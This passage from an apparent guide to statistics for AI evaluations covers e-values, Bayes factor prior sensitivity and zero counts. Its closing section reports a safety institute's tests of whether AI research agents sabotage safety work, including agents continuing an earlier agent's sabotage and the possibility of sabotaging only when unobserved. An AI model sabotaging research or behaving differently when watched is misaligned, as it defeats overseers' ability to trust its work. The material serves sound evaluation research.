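For a single before-and-after comparison where responses are easy to collect and grade, a test with a fixed sample size or a few planned looks usually has more statistical power on the same data. E-values are more attractive when experts must grade each response, or when a regulator wants to keep checking a model without setting an end date.

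### Detecting a shift after an update

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test for that kind of continued checking. The auditor sends each prompt to the original model and the updated one, and an automated scorer gives each response a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network, trained on the earlier prompts, sets the next bet. If the network assigns φ(b) to the original model's score and φ(b′) to the updated model's score, the payout is

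(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here ε is the largest shift treated as too small to matter. Dividing by exp(ε) reduces the payoff of every bet enough that a shift no bigger than ε yields no expected profit. Richter and colleagues measure the shift by the largest average difference that such a network could find between the two sets of scores. For yes-or-no labels, this difference can't exceed the change in the behaviour rate, so ε = 0.01 tolerates any change of up to one percentage point.

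They fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training, saved ten versions of each, and scored the toxicity of their responses. With ε set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a separate experiment on translation quality, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly every run after only 100 prompts.

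Choosing ε was harder. One option was the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, about 0.004. With 4,000 prompts and tolerances this low, the test flagged all five versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. But at two higher tolerances, 3 of 24 tests on one of those versions reported a shift beyond ε even though the estimated distance was within ε. Chance would produce at least three such errors about 12% of the time, but the distance estimate may also have been too low. For some of the more toxic models, the estimates kept rising until the researchers had used the whole data set. The test can also miss behaviour that appears only on rare trigger prompts, which a general sample may not contain.

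### Audits that search for failures

Auditors often choose the next test case based on the last result, and may examine only 10 to 50 cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies e-values to this kind of search. The auditor tests the hypothesis that the model performs acceptably on every group of inputs above a minimum size, such as 5% of the total. The auditor can bet against any group at any time, and capital of $20 shows that at least one group falls below the standard.

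A second bet is against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group within a set number of cases. If this bet reaches $20 first, the model passes the audit. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test can usefully pass a model before all of those cases have been used.

Zhou and colleagues tried the method on 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated answers that were less accurate in chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with as few as 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who had to learn where to look needed more, but still found failures much more often than auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The adaptive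 auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

Auditors with fixed plans often passed models that had a failing group. These verdicts were statistically correct, because a pass meant only that that auditor's search had not found a failure, but a reader could easily take it as proof that the model was reliable. The method also tests one model against a standard, so it can't show that training changed anything. After training, an evaluator could use it to look for kinds of prompt on which the behaviour is still too common.

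## How the prior over effect sizes can reverse a Bayes factor

An e-value's limit on false alarms holds even if the prior is badly chosen, but a bad prior can make a Bayes factor misleading as a measure of evidence. Two analysts with the same 32 and 17 cases can disagree about which hypothesis the data support if they use different priors.

### The formula, one factor at a time

The earlier calculation of a Bayes factor with a normal prior centred on zero has a compact form. Let k be the prior variance divided by the squared standard error, or τ²/s². Then

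BF01 = √(1 + k) × exp[−(z²/2) × k/(1 + k)]

where z is still the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, and values above 1 favour the null hypothesis.

The first factor, √(1 + k), is the penalty for spreading the prior over effects that did not occur. It keeps growing as the prior gets wider.

The second factor rewards the alternative for fitting the estimate better than zero does. It equals 1 when k is zero and shrinks as the prior widens, but it can't fall below exp(−z²/2), so the reward in the worked example can never exceed a factor of 10.4. The penalty has no such limit, so a wide enough prior will always make the Bayes factor favour the null.

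With a prior scale of 1, k is 10.6, the penalty is 3.4 and the reward is 8.5. Dividing the reward by the penalty gives a BF10 of 2.5, which favours a change. With a scale of 5, the reward rises only to 10.3 while the penalty rises to 16.3, so BF10 falls to 0.63 and favours no change.

The table gives results for five zero-centred priors and two informed priors, all computed from the same counts. The last two columns omit the null hypothesis, so an effect of zero gets no special weight.

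| Prior on the log odds ratio | Odds ratios holding 95% of the prior | BF10 | Probability that the rate fell | Estimated fall in the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centred on zero, scale 0.2 | 0.68 to 1.5 | 1.7 | 88% | 18% |
| Centred on zero, scale 0.5 | 0.38 to 2.7 | 2.9 | 97% | 38% |
| Centred on zero, scale 1 | 0.14 to 7.1 | 2.5 | 98% | 45% |
| Centred on zero, scale 2 | 0.02 to 50 | 1.5 | 98% | 48% |
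| Centred on zero, scale 5 | 1/18,000 to 18,000 | 0.63 | 98% | 48% |
| Centred on a halving, scale 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.99 | 6.8 | 99.8% | 49% |
| Centred on a tenfold fall, scale 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.014 | over 99.9% | 75% |

As the prior's scale increases from 1 to 5, the probability that the rate fell hardly changes, but BF10 drops by a factor of four and crosses 1. The Savage–Dickey density ratio explains the difference. For a null hypothesis like this one, BF10 equals the prior density at zero divided by the posterior density at zero. The wider prior spreads the same total probability over a much larger range, so its density at zero falls from 0.40 to 0.08. The posterior density at zero falls only from 0.16 to 0.13, because the data largely determine the posterior in both cases.

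More data don't remove this dependence. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, warn that the prior affects a Bayes factor even when the data are strongly informative. Once the prior is much wider than the standard error, doubling its scale halves BF10, however many responses the evaluator has collected. (If BF10 is 10,000, of course, nobody will mind losing half of it.)

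The prior also affects the posterior. A prior scale of 0.2 reduces the estimated fall in the odds to 18%, because a halving is very unlikely under that prior. Narrow priors distort the estimate most, while very wide priors barely affect it but distort the Bayes factor most. An analyst who picks a wide prior to be cautious when estimating an effect therefore can't safely reuse it for a test.

The 98% can't replace the Bayes factor, because it assumes that the rate changed and is only the probability that the change went in a particular direction. Schad and colleagues object that the probability of a direction doesn't measure how much evidence there is for an effect, and they admit that two of them had mistakenly treated it as if it did in earlier papers.

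The Bayes factors from the two informed priors differ far more than those from the five default ones. A developer who predicted roughly a halving gets a Bayes factor of 6.8 for an effect. This exceeds the earlier table's ceiling of 2.9, which applies only to normal priors centred on zero. A developer who predicted roughly a tenfold fall gets a BF01 of about 72, which most verbal scales would call very strong evidence for no change. Yet if that developer's alternative is true, the rate almost certainly fell, by an estimated 75%. As in the earlier comparison with an exact tenfold cut, the Bayes factor favours the null because the data are more probable under no change than under the predicted fall.

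### The flip point

For priors centred on zero, Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, worked out exactly where the Bayes factor changes sides. His theorem says that if z is more than 1 in either direction, there is a single value k* at which the Bayes factor equals 1. It satisfies

(1 + k*) ln(1 + k*) = z²k*

The data favour the alternative below k* and the null above it. Setting BF01 to 1 and taking logarithms gives the equation.

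The proof that there is only one such value takes a few lines. When k is zero, the alternative is the same as the null, so BF01 is 1. The slope of its logarithm is

[(1 + k) − z²] / [2(1 + k)²]

which is negative until k reaches z² − 1 and positive afterwards. So BF01 first falls below 1, reaches its lowest point at k = z² − 1, and then rises without limit. It has to cross 1 on the way up, and because it never turns down again, it crosses only once.

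Every result with p below 0.05 has z above 1.96, so every such result has a flip point. Lovric's first example has z = 2 and 50 observations, each with a standard deviation of 1, and its flip point is a prior scale of 0.99. An analyst who uses a scale of 0.8 gets a BF01 of 0.83, and one who uses 1.5 gets 1.47. Lovric considers both scales reasonable and stresses that the analysts reach opposite conclusions.

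The two analysts reach opposite conclusions if they treat a Bayes factor of 1 as a decision threshold. But 0.83 and 1.47 are both so close to 1 that neither analyst has learned much, and both count as weak evidence under the usual labels. The highest BF10 that any normal prior centred on zero could give for these data is about 2.2. The example is therefore better evidence that z = 2 is a weak result than that Bayes factors are inconsistent.

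His second example is more serious. With z = 1.96 and 5,000 observations, BF01 rises 33-fold, from 0.62 at a prior scale of 0.05 to 20.7 at a scale of 2. The higher value counts as strong evidence for the null. Lovric calls this range of priors scientifically defensible, but a scale of 2 puts more than 60% of the prior weight on effects larger than one standard deviation. That is hard to defend in a clinical trial, the setting he suggests, when the observed effect is 0.028 standard deviations. Even if the range stops at 0.707, a common software default, BF01 still rises 12-fold, to 7.3.

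Heavier-tailed priors behave similarly. Lovric repeated the first example with the Cauchy prior that popular software uses, and its default scale gave a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1.

In the worked example, k* is about 102, so the Bayes factor reverses at a prior scale of about 3.1. To get a Bayes factor that favours no change, an analyst would need a prior whose central 95% runs from a 430-fold fall in the odds to a 430-fold rise. Such a rise would take a behaviour rate of 6.4% to 97%. The prior would also put nearly half its weight on changes in the odds of more than tenfold in either direction.

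OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra's resistance to planted instructions imply that the odds of failure fell about 19-fold, so a prior that allows for falls of that size is sensible for training aimed at one specific failure. But a prior centred on zero gives equal weight to a 19-fold rise, which almost nobody would expect from safety training. If the analyst keeps only the half of the prior that covers falls, the Bayes factor reverses only when the prior's scale reaches about 6.2, which is wider than a developer could plausibly defend.

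For these counts, changing the scale of a zero-centred prior won't reverse the Bayes factor unless the prior is unreasonable. At scales from 0.2 to 2, BF10 stays between 1.5 and 2.9, which is weak evidence for a change. The prediction of a tenfold fall does reverse it, because it moves the centre of the prior away from zero. Priors placed directly on the two rates can also reverse it.

Stronger results are even less likely to reverse. If only 11 responses had shown the behaviour after training, the Bayes factor at a scale of 1 would have been about 26 in favour of an effect, and it would have favoured no effect only at scales above about 47. Reversals are mainly a problem for results near the conventional threshold and for very large tests.

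### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The value of k depends on the standard error as well as the prior scale. An analyst can therefore reach the flip point without changing the prior by collecting more data, provided that z stays the same. For example, evaluators could reach it by repeating the worked example on larger and larger samples, if the p-value came out at about 0.03 each time.

| Responses per version | Cases before and after | Fall in the odds | BF01 at scale 1 | Scale at which the Bayes factor flips |
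| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 32 and 17 | 49% | 0.40 | 3.1 |
| 5,000 | 268 and 222 | 18% | 1.1 | 0.87 |
| 50,000 | 2,524 and 2,376 | 6% | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| 500,000 | 24,733 and 24,267 | 2% | 10.5 | 0.09 |

All four results are significant at the 0.05 level. With the same default prior, the first is weak evidence for a change and the last is fairly strong evidence against one. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Dennis Lindley's 1957 article made it famous, but Wagenmakers and Ly (2021) show in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that Harold Jeffreys had described it in 1935, in his first paper on such tests. Jeffreys's example compared two proportions, as this one does.

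*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (Robert, 2013) gives a starker example. With z = 1.96, a prior as wide as the spread of a single observation, and 16,818 observations, an analyst who started at even odds becomes 95% sure of the null hypothesis. An analyst who started at 10 to 1 in favour of the null needs only 164 observations to become 95% sure of it.

Jeffreys traced the effect to the alternative hypothesis. If z is fixed, the null hypothesis predicts the result equally well at every sample size, but as the standard error shrinks, a narrower range of effects fits the data. The data in the first row of the table are reasonably compatible with falls in the odds of 6% to 72%, while those in the last row are compatible only with falls of about 0.2% to 4%. A prior of scale 1 gives that narrow range very little weight, so the average prediction under the alternative gets worse.

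Wagenmakers and Ly make the same point without a continuous prior, using a simplified version of an example by the statistician Jack Good. Someone draws 19,000 times from a bag of ten white and black balls, replacing the ball each time. The null hypothesis is that five balls are white. White comes up 9,690 times, or 51%, and p is about 0.006. But the alternative closest to this result is six white balls, which predicts 60%. The result is unlikely with five white balls but far less likely with six, so it favours the null despite the small p-value.

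Unlike the hypotheses about the bag, the possible values of a behaviour rate have no gaps between them. Training could have cut the odds by exactly 2%, which would explain the last row of the table very well. The Bayes factor favours the null in that row only because the analyst's prior gave such tiny effects almost no weight. With a prior scale of 0.02, the same counts would give a BF10 of about 2.8.

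The conflict can also arise within a single Bayesian analysis. Wagenmakers and Ly constructed three data sets, with 20, 82 and 332 observations, in which a Bayesian analysis gives the same 98% probability that an effect is positive if it exists. BF10 is 2 in the smallest, 1 in the next and 1/2 in the largest. An analyst can therefore be nearly certain of the direction of any effect while becoming more doubtful that there is one. Wagenmakers and Ly call this counter-intuitive but not incoherent. They add that the paradox appears whenever the sceptic's prior is more concentrated around zero than the proponent's, even if the null isn't exact.

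The table does not show what happens when an evaluator keeps collecting responses, because, as Robert points out, z does not stay at 2 as a sample grows. If training really changed the rate, z grows with the square root of the sample size, and the Bayes factor eventually favours a change by an arbitrarily large factor. If training did nothing, z fluctuates around zero and the Bayes factor increasingly supports the null. A z of 2 in a very large test usually means that the effect is tiny, that chance produced an unusual result, or that the test has a small flaw, such as a slightly biased judge.

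Users of p-values can avoid most of the conflict with Bayes factors by lowering the threshold as the sample grows. Jeffreys suggested this in 1938, and Egon Pearson, one of the founders of the standard theory of testing, later called it "quite legitimate". With a prior scale of 1 and behaviour rates near 5%, the Bayes factor favours neither hypothesis at a p-value of about 0.10 for 500 responses per version, 0.03 for 5,000, 0.008 for 50,000 and 0.002 for 500,000. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) derives a boundary of this kind for a broad class of models, and finds that its leading term is the logarithm of the sample size and that the prior affects only the constants.

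In 1957, Maurice Bartlett proposed the opposite adjustment, narrowing the prior as the planned sample grows, reasoning that people collect large samples when they expect small effects. Wagenmakers and Ly object that the data could then never provide convincing support for the null, because the alternative would increasingly resemble the null. They also note that people collect large samples for other reasons, such as when data are easy to collect. That is usually why a model evaluation has 50,000 responses, so the sample size is weak evidence of the effect its designers expected.

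### Are default priors prejudiced against small effects?

Simonsohn (2015), in *The Default Bayesian Test is Prejudiced Against Small Effects*, argues that the default Bayesian test in psychology in effect compares an effect of zero with a "biggish" one. When the true effect is small but not zero, the test tends to favour zero.

He simulated studies that each had a 50% chance of finding a significant result. When the true effect was 0.64 standard deviations, the default Bayes factor wrongly supported the null by at least 3 to 1 in about 5% of studies. When the true effect was 0.28, this error was about five times as common. Studies of smaller effects needed larger samples to keep the same power, so the errors became more common as the samples grew.

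His other example is an experiment in which Facebook showed users pictures of friends who had voted. This raised voting by 0.39%, with p = 0.02, but the default Bayes factor favoured no effect by 35 to 1.

The default prior was never meant for nudges to voter turnout. Under the normal-prior formula, a p-value of 0.02 can produce a ratio of 35 to 1 in favour of no effect only if the prior scale is about 500 times the standard error, or more than 200 times the observed effect. Any scale below about six times the observed effect would have favoured an effect, though by no more than about 4 to 1.

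Small changes can matter just as much in model safety. In the table of growing samples, the fall from 2,524 to 2,376 cases in 50,000 responses would mean about 3,000 fewer cases per million similar conversations. If training had instead raised the count from 2,376 to 2,524, the default Bayes factor would have favoured no change by the same 3.3 to 1. A developer could then report moderate evidence that nothing had changed, even though there was a 98% probability that any change was for the worse.

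Richard Morey, who helped develop the default tests, replied the next day in *All about that "bias, bias, bias" (it's no trouble)* (Morey, 2015). He says that the defaults are a family of priors with an adjustable scale, and that anyone looking for a small effect should adjust it. He also argues that any sensible measure of evidence must count a very small observed effect as support for the null in small samples, and as evidence against it only in larger ones. He reasons that the measure must be neutral when there are no data. As the sample grows, support for the null should increase if the observed effect is exactly zero, while evidence against the null must eventually become overwhelming if the effect is anything else. Two nearly equal observed effects should also give nearly equal evidence, so a very small effect must at first be treated much like zero.

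For an observed 10% fall in the odds, with behaviour rates near 5% and a prior scale of 1, BF01 rises from 3.4 with 500 responses per version to 5.7 with 5,000. It falls to 1.6 with 20,000, and with 50,000 the Bayes factor favours a change by about 19 to 1.

This is a good defence of the general pattern, but it doesn't fully answer Simonsohn. Morey holds the observed effect fixed while the sample grows. In Simonsohn's simulations the true effect shrank as the sample grew, as in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, and the errors became more common. Morey's argument also doesn't establish how small an effect must be for the Bayes factor to favour the null, or how large the sample must get before it stops doing so, which he says depends on the prior. Telling users to adjust the prior's scale is sound advice, but Simonsohn was writing for the majority of researchers who, in his account, keep the default.

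An evaluator could instead test zero against the smallest change that would matter, such as a 10% cut in the odds. That removes the bias towards large effects, but the two hypotheses now make almost the same predictions. In the worked example, the Bayes factor for a 10% cut against no change is 2.0. If the estimate had been exactly zero, the data would have favoured no change by only 1.06 to 1. The evaluator would need far more responses to learn much from this test.

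Robert (2015), in *The expected demise of the Bayes factor*, finds that Jeffreys's reasons for using a Cauchy prior justify its heavy tails but not its scale, whose choice involves "arbitrariness to a rather high degree". He asked to see how much the scale affected the numerical result, and Lovric's theorem is a response to that request. Robert also complains that a Bayes factor is a single number with no indication of its uncertainty.

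Robert, a Bayesian, would replace the test with an estimate. He proposes treating each data point as a draw from a mixture of the two models and estimating each model's weight in the mixture. A weight close to 0 or 1 shows that one model accounts for nearly all the data. In simulations with up to 500 observations from a normal distribution, the estimated weight moved towards the correct model faster than the usual posterior probability did.

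The method doesn't transfer well to counts of a behaviour. Suppose that after training, some responses follow the old behaviour rate and the rest follow a new one. With yes-or-no labels, we can estimate only the overall rate, so we can't distinguish a moderate change in every response from a large change in some of them. The conclusion would then depend on the prior, which is the problem Robert set out to avoid.

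### Different priors as different hypotheses

Defenders of Bayes factors have a more direct answer to all of these examples. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) argues that different priors encode different hypotheses, so an analyst who changes the prior is asking a different question and should expect the answer to change. On this view, Lovric is wrong to say that his two analysts are testing identical hypotheses, because they compare the same null with different alternatives.

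This argument is entirely convincing for the two informed priors in the worked example. "The training roughly halved the odds" and "the training cut the odds roughly tenfold" are different claims, and the same data can support one and count heavily against the other. A method that gave both developers the same number would be worse because it would not penalise the second developer's bad prediction.

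This argument is much less convincing for scales of 0.8 and 1.5. Nobody has a theory of safety training that implies a standard deviation of 0.8 for log odds ratios. The two analysts would describe their hypothesis in the same words ("the training changed the rate, probably not by a huge amount") and would be surprised to learn that they disagreed. The calculation requires a precise prior, but their beliefs are vague, so the two Bayes factors differ because of details that neither analyst believes in.

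Bartoš and colleagues accept part of this. They write that modest changes to a prior should not produce qualitatively different conclusions, and that analysts need a sensitivity analysis to check. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) gives similar advice to researchers who work with language models, recommending one test for each reasonable prior.

The reply also assumes that the reader knows which question the analyst asked, but someone who sees only a Bayes factor in a summary doesn't. Suppose a report gives only a Bayes factor of 1.5 for a change. In the worked example, prior scales of 2 and about 0.17 both produce that figure. The first prior allows for fiftyfold changes in the odds, while the second puts 95% of its weight on changes of no more than about 40%. The Bayes factor is low under the first because that prior includes enormous effects that didn't occur, and under the second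 because that prior leaves out effects as large as the one observed. A reader who doesn't know which prior was used can't tell whether it should be narrower or wider.

The developer who predicted a tenfold fall could mislead readers much more badly by reporting only a BF01 of 72. Most people would take this to mean that the data favour no change by 72 to 1, and would conclude that the training failed. The calculation shows only that the data favour no change by 72 to 1 over a fall of between about fivefold and twentyfold. If the developer also reports that range and the two counts, readers can see that the behaviour became about half as common and that the developer's forecast was wrong.

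A p-value on its own can also mislead, but a reader can check it from the counts and the name of the test. To check a Bayes factor, the reader also needs the prior, which "BF10 = 2.5" doesn't include. With the estimate, its standard error and the formula at the start of this section, a reader can calculate the Bayes factor for any normal prior centred on zero, including one that matches their own beliefs.

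## Rare behaviours and zero counts

In the worked example, widening a zero-centred prior on the log odds ratio changes which hypothesis the Bayes factor favours only at implausible scales. Putting the prior on the two behaviour rates instead changes it at a default setting of popular software. The choice between these priors matters most when a behaviour appears in few responses or none, as is usual for the most dangerous behaviours. If a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 responses, a test with 500 responses would miss it about 95% of the time, but the model would still do it about 100 times in a million conversations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that heavy use can make an improbable failure almost certain to happen eventually.

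### What a count of zero rules out

If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent responses are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a count of zero:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a behaviour appears in none of n responses, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n for its rate. With no cases in 500 responses, the limit is 0.6%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30.

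When the count is zero, the standard confidence interval shrinks to a single point at zero, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that bootstrap and Student intervals do the same.

A Bayesian estimate avoids that, but it depends heavily on the prior. After no cases in 500, a uniform prior gives an average rate of 0.2%. Jeffreys's prior for a proportion, which puts more weight near 0% and 100%, gives 0.1%. Both priors are supposed to be uninformative, yet their estimates differ by 1,000 cases per million conversations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about conflicts like this and recommends a prior based on what the analyst knows. It adds that a deliberately cautious prior can backfire when someone uses the result in a later decision.

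### Two standard tests of two rates

The more popular Bayes factor for two proportions comes from work by Gunel and Dickey in 1974. Under the alternative hypothesis, each version's behaviour rate has its own beta prior, a flexible distribution on the range from 0% to 100%:

p₁ ~ Beta(a, a) and p₂ ~ Beta(a, a), independently

The default, a = 1, makes every rate equally likely. Under the null hypothesis, both versions share one rate, whose prior is also uniform by default.

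Kass and Vaidyanathan proposed the other test in 1992, and the software of Gronau and colleagues uses it. It works with log odds:

log odds before = β − θ/2 and log odds after = β + θ/2

Here β is the average log odds and θ is still the log odds ratio. By default, β has the same normal prior as θ, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.

The first test has a simple closed form, which Jamil, Ly and colleagues (2016), in *Default “Gunel and Dickey” Bayes factors for contingency tables*, give for the default setting. With y₁ cases in n₁ responses and y₂ in n₂,

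BF01 = [C(n₁, y₁) × C(n₂, y₂) / C(n₁ + n₂, y₁ + y₂)] × (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(n₁ + n₂ + 1)

where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from n.

The formula follows from counting. Under the alternative, every count from 0 to 500 is equally likely for each version, so any particular pair of counts has a probability of 1/501². Under the null, every total from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, so a total of 49 has a probability of 1/1,001. Those 49 cases then divide at random between the two versions, as in Fisher's exact test, and a split of exactly 32 and 17 has a probability of 0.0105. The Bayes factor is therefore

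BF01 = 0.0105 × 501²/1,001 = 2.6

This test gives a Bayes factor of 2.6 to 1 in favour of no change, even though the p-value for the same counts is about 0.03. The log-odds test, with its default settings, gives about 2.4 to 1 in favour of a change.

Neither result is strong, but an evaluator who reported only one of them would give the wrong impression of how settled the matter is. The first test still favours no change, by 1.3 to 1, when restricted to falls in the rate. It also favours no change when a is raised to 5, which gives more weight to smaller differences under the alternative and lowers BF01 only to about 1.9. Yet the same uniform priors give a 98% probability that the rate fell, if it changed at all.

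The two tests disagree even more about zero counts. With no cases in either group of 100, the first part of the formula is 1, because zero cases can be split in only one way. The rest is

101²/201 = 10,201/201 = 50.75

*A Puzzle of Proportions* (Dablander, Huth and colleagues, 2021) reports that the log-odds test gives a Bayes factor of 1.40 for the same data. By the usual labels, 1.40 is hardly evidence at all, while the other result is very strong evidence that nothing changed. The table compares the tests at 500 responses per version.

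| Cases before and after | Fisher's exact p | Independent uniform priors | Default log-odds priors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 and 17 | 0.04 | 2.6 for no change | 2.4 for a change |
| 6 and 0 | 0.03 | 3.9 for no change | 2.0 for a change |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 251 for no change | 1.5 for no change |

In the second row, a dangerous behaviour has disappeared, which is the result a developer would most like to report. Under the independent test, this result is moderate evidence that the training had no effect.

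### Null results in medicine

The same disagreement has affected published research. In *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018) applied the independent test to 43 findings of no effect from the 2015 volume of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Every Bayes factor favoured the null hypothesis, most of them strongly. Hoekstra and colleagues expected this general pattern to hold for a broad range of priors.

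Dablander and colleagues reanalysed 39 of those results with both tests. The median BF01 was 12.30 with independent priors and 4.79 with log-odds priors. In a comparison of two human papillomavirus vaccines, the independent test gave values of around 100 on several outcomes, while the log-odds test gave none above 10.

The paper's main example is a trial of blood pressure treatment in pregnancy, in which 15 of 493 women in one group and 13 of 488 in the other lost the pregnancy. Dablander and colleagues report a BF01 of 12.30 from the independent test and 1.17 from the log-odds test. Those figures don't match the printed counts, which give about 35 with the closed formula for the independent test and about 2.7 with the log-odds test. Either way, the BF01 from the independent test is at least ten times the one from the log-odds test.

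In all 39 cases the two tests at least favoured the same hypothesis, but they disagreed on a large trial of aspirin, in which 26 of 11,034 people on placebo had fatal heart attacks, against 10 of 11,037 on aspirin. The independent test favours no effect by about 20 to 1, while the log-odds test favours an effect by about 5 to 1. Aspirin appears to have cut these deaths by more than half, so the independent test's result is hard to believe.

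An ordinary sensitivity analysis might not reveal the problem. Dablander and colleagues varied a from 1 to 5 in one test and the prior scale from 1 to 2 in the other. In 12 of the 39 comparisons, mostly those with very low rates, the two ranges of Bayes factors did not overlap. An evaluator who varied only the width of one kind of prior would have wrongly concluded that the result was robust.

### What each prior predicts for the second group

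The cause is easiest to see by taking the two groups in turn. Suppose the first group has no cases in 100, and give the shared rate a uniform prior in both tests, so that they differ only in how they treat a change. (In the log-odds test, this means replacing the normal prior on β with a logistic one.) The hypotheses then make these predictions about the second group:

1. If nothing changed, the second group has the same rate as the first, which is probably around 1% or lower. The probability of another zero is 101/201, or about 50%.
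2. If the rates are independent, the first group provides no information about the second. Every count from 0 to 100 is still equally likely, so another zero has a probability of 1/101, or about 1%.
3. If the log odds ratio has a normal prior with a scale of 1, the second group's odds are probably within a factor of seven of the first group's. Its rate is therefore probably low too, and another zero has a probability of about 40%.

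Given the first zero, the second is 50 times more probable under the null hypothesis than under the independent alternative, but only slightly more probable than under the log-odds alternative. The full Bayes factor for the log-odds case is about 1.1, or 1.40 with the default normal prior on β.

The independent test's Bayes factor of 50.75 therefore mostly reflects how implausible its alternative hypothesis was from the start. Under independent uniform priors, the average prediction is that the new model will show the behaviour in half of its responses. A developer who has seen the behaviour in none of 100 responses wouldn't expect further training to have that effect.

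The gap narrows as the rates approach 50%. If both groups have 50 cases in 100, the independent test gives 5.70 and the log-odds test 3.67. When the first rate is 50%, the uniform prior gives a 20% probability that the second is within 10 percentage points of it. When the first rate is zero, that probability falls to 10%, because the second rate can differ in only one direction. Under the independent test's prior, large changes are therefore more likely for rare behaviours than for common ones. Under the log-odds test's prior they are less likely, because a rise from 5% to 10% is a log odds ratio of 0.75, while a rise from 50% to 55% is 0.20.

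Dablander and colleagues found that the logit transformation (the switch from rates to log odds) causes the gap, rather than the independence of the two priors. They built a third test with strongly dependent rates, but with the prior on the plain difference between them. Like the independent test, it gave the strongest support for no change when both rates were close to 0% or 100%. Under such a prior, a typical change is perhaps 20 percentage points whether the starting rate is 50% or zero. If a change of that size were still typical after a zero in the first group, a zero in the second would have a probability of roughly 4%, which is higher than 1% but far below 40%. They acknowledge that dependence is still necessary, because without it the first group could not affect the prediction for the second.

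They recommend the log-odds test as the new default, as does the tutorial *Bayesian Tests of Two Proportions*. This seems right for safety interventions, because training could plausibly halve a behaviour's rate from almost any starting point. A 20-percentage-point change, by contrast, is impossible for most rare behaviours and would be alarming for the rest.

The default normal prior on β can still suit rare behaviours poorly, because it is centred on a rate of 50% and makes very low rates improbable. If an evaluator learns that the old version's rate is 6.4%, the default log-odds prior gives an 88% probability that the new version's rate is higher, only slightly better than the 94% from independent uniform priors. An evaluator who knows that the behaviour is rare can centre the prior on β at −3, a rate of about 5%, which lowers the probability to about 44%.

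### Zero cases of sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* gives a real example of very low counts. It placed four Claude models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) in simulated jobs as research agents inside an AI company. Its 297 scenarios vary the purpose of the research, the method and whether the work threatens the model's own continued operation. None of the models sabotaged the research unprompted.

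The announcement doesn't give the number of runs per model. If each model attempted each scenario once and the runs were independent, the rule of three puts the upper limit at 3/297, or about 1%. Such a model could still commit up to 100 acts of sabotage in 10,000 similar research tasks. Repeated runs would lower the limit only to the extent that they added independent information. If related scenarios made the 297 runs worth only 60 independent ones, the limit would be 5%.

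The researchers arrived at zero after human reviewers attributed the judge model's flags to errors by the judge. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round in which reviewers checked a subset of the flagged transcripts and found only false alarms. Reviewing flagged transcripts removes false alarms but can't find sabotage that the judge missed. If the judge caught only 60% of real cases, the 1% limit would rise to about 1.7%.

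The 1% limit applies only to scenarios like these, under test conditions. No formula accounts for the larger uncertainty about whether the models would behave the same way outside a test. When asked, all four could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use, and Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage research only when confident of not being caught.

The zeros are very weak evidence about whether sabotage became rarer from one version to the next. Suppose the old version sabotaged 0.5% of tasks and the new one 0.05%. That would be a tenfold improvement, but about one time in five, 297 runs of each version would produce no sabotage from either. A tenfold deterioration would be just as easy to miss. An evaluator would need roughly 2,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting such a change.

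With no sabotage in 297 runs of each version, the independent test gives a BF01 of 149 and the log-odds test gives about 1.5. A developer could truthfully report the 149 as "extreme" evidence that the sabotage rate had not changed, but it is that large mostly because the test's alternative hypothesis puts so much prior probability on very high rates. The upper limits are more informative. They show that both rates are probably below about 1%, so any change in percentage points must be small, but they don't usefully limit the ratio between the rates.

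Pooling the four models would give no cases in 1,188 runs and an upper limit of about 0.25%. But that limit applies to each model only if all four have the same rate, so it can't be used to argue that the rate stayed the same.

Testing a related behaviour that occurs more often can reveal more about changes between versions. UK AISI also gave each model a history in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the work. Opus 4.6 actively continued the sabotage in 3% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Mythos Preview in 7%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

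The strength of this evidence again depends on the number of runs. If Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had 100 independent runs each, 3 cases against 0 would give a p-value of 0.25 on Fisher's exact test. With 300 runs each, 9 against 0 would give 0.004, and even the independent Bayes factor would favour a difference by 3.6 to 1. But these figures measure whether a model continues someone else's sabotage, and UK AISI describes the relationship between that and starting sabotage as unclear.

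## Claims that a safety measure changed nothing else

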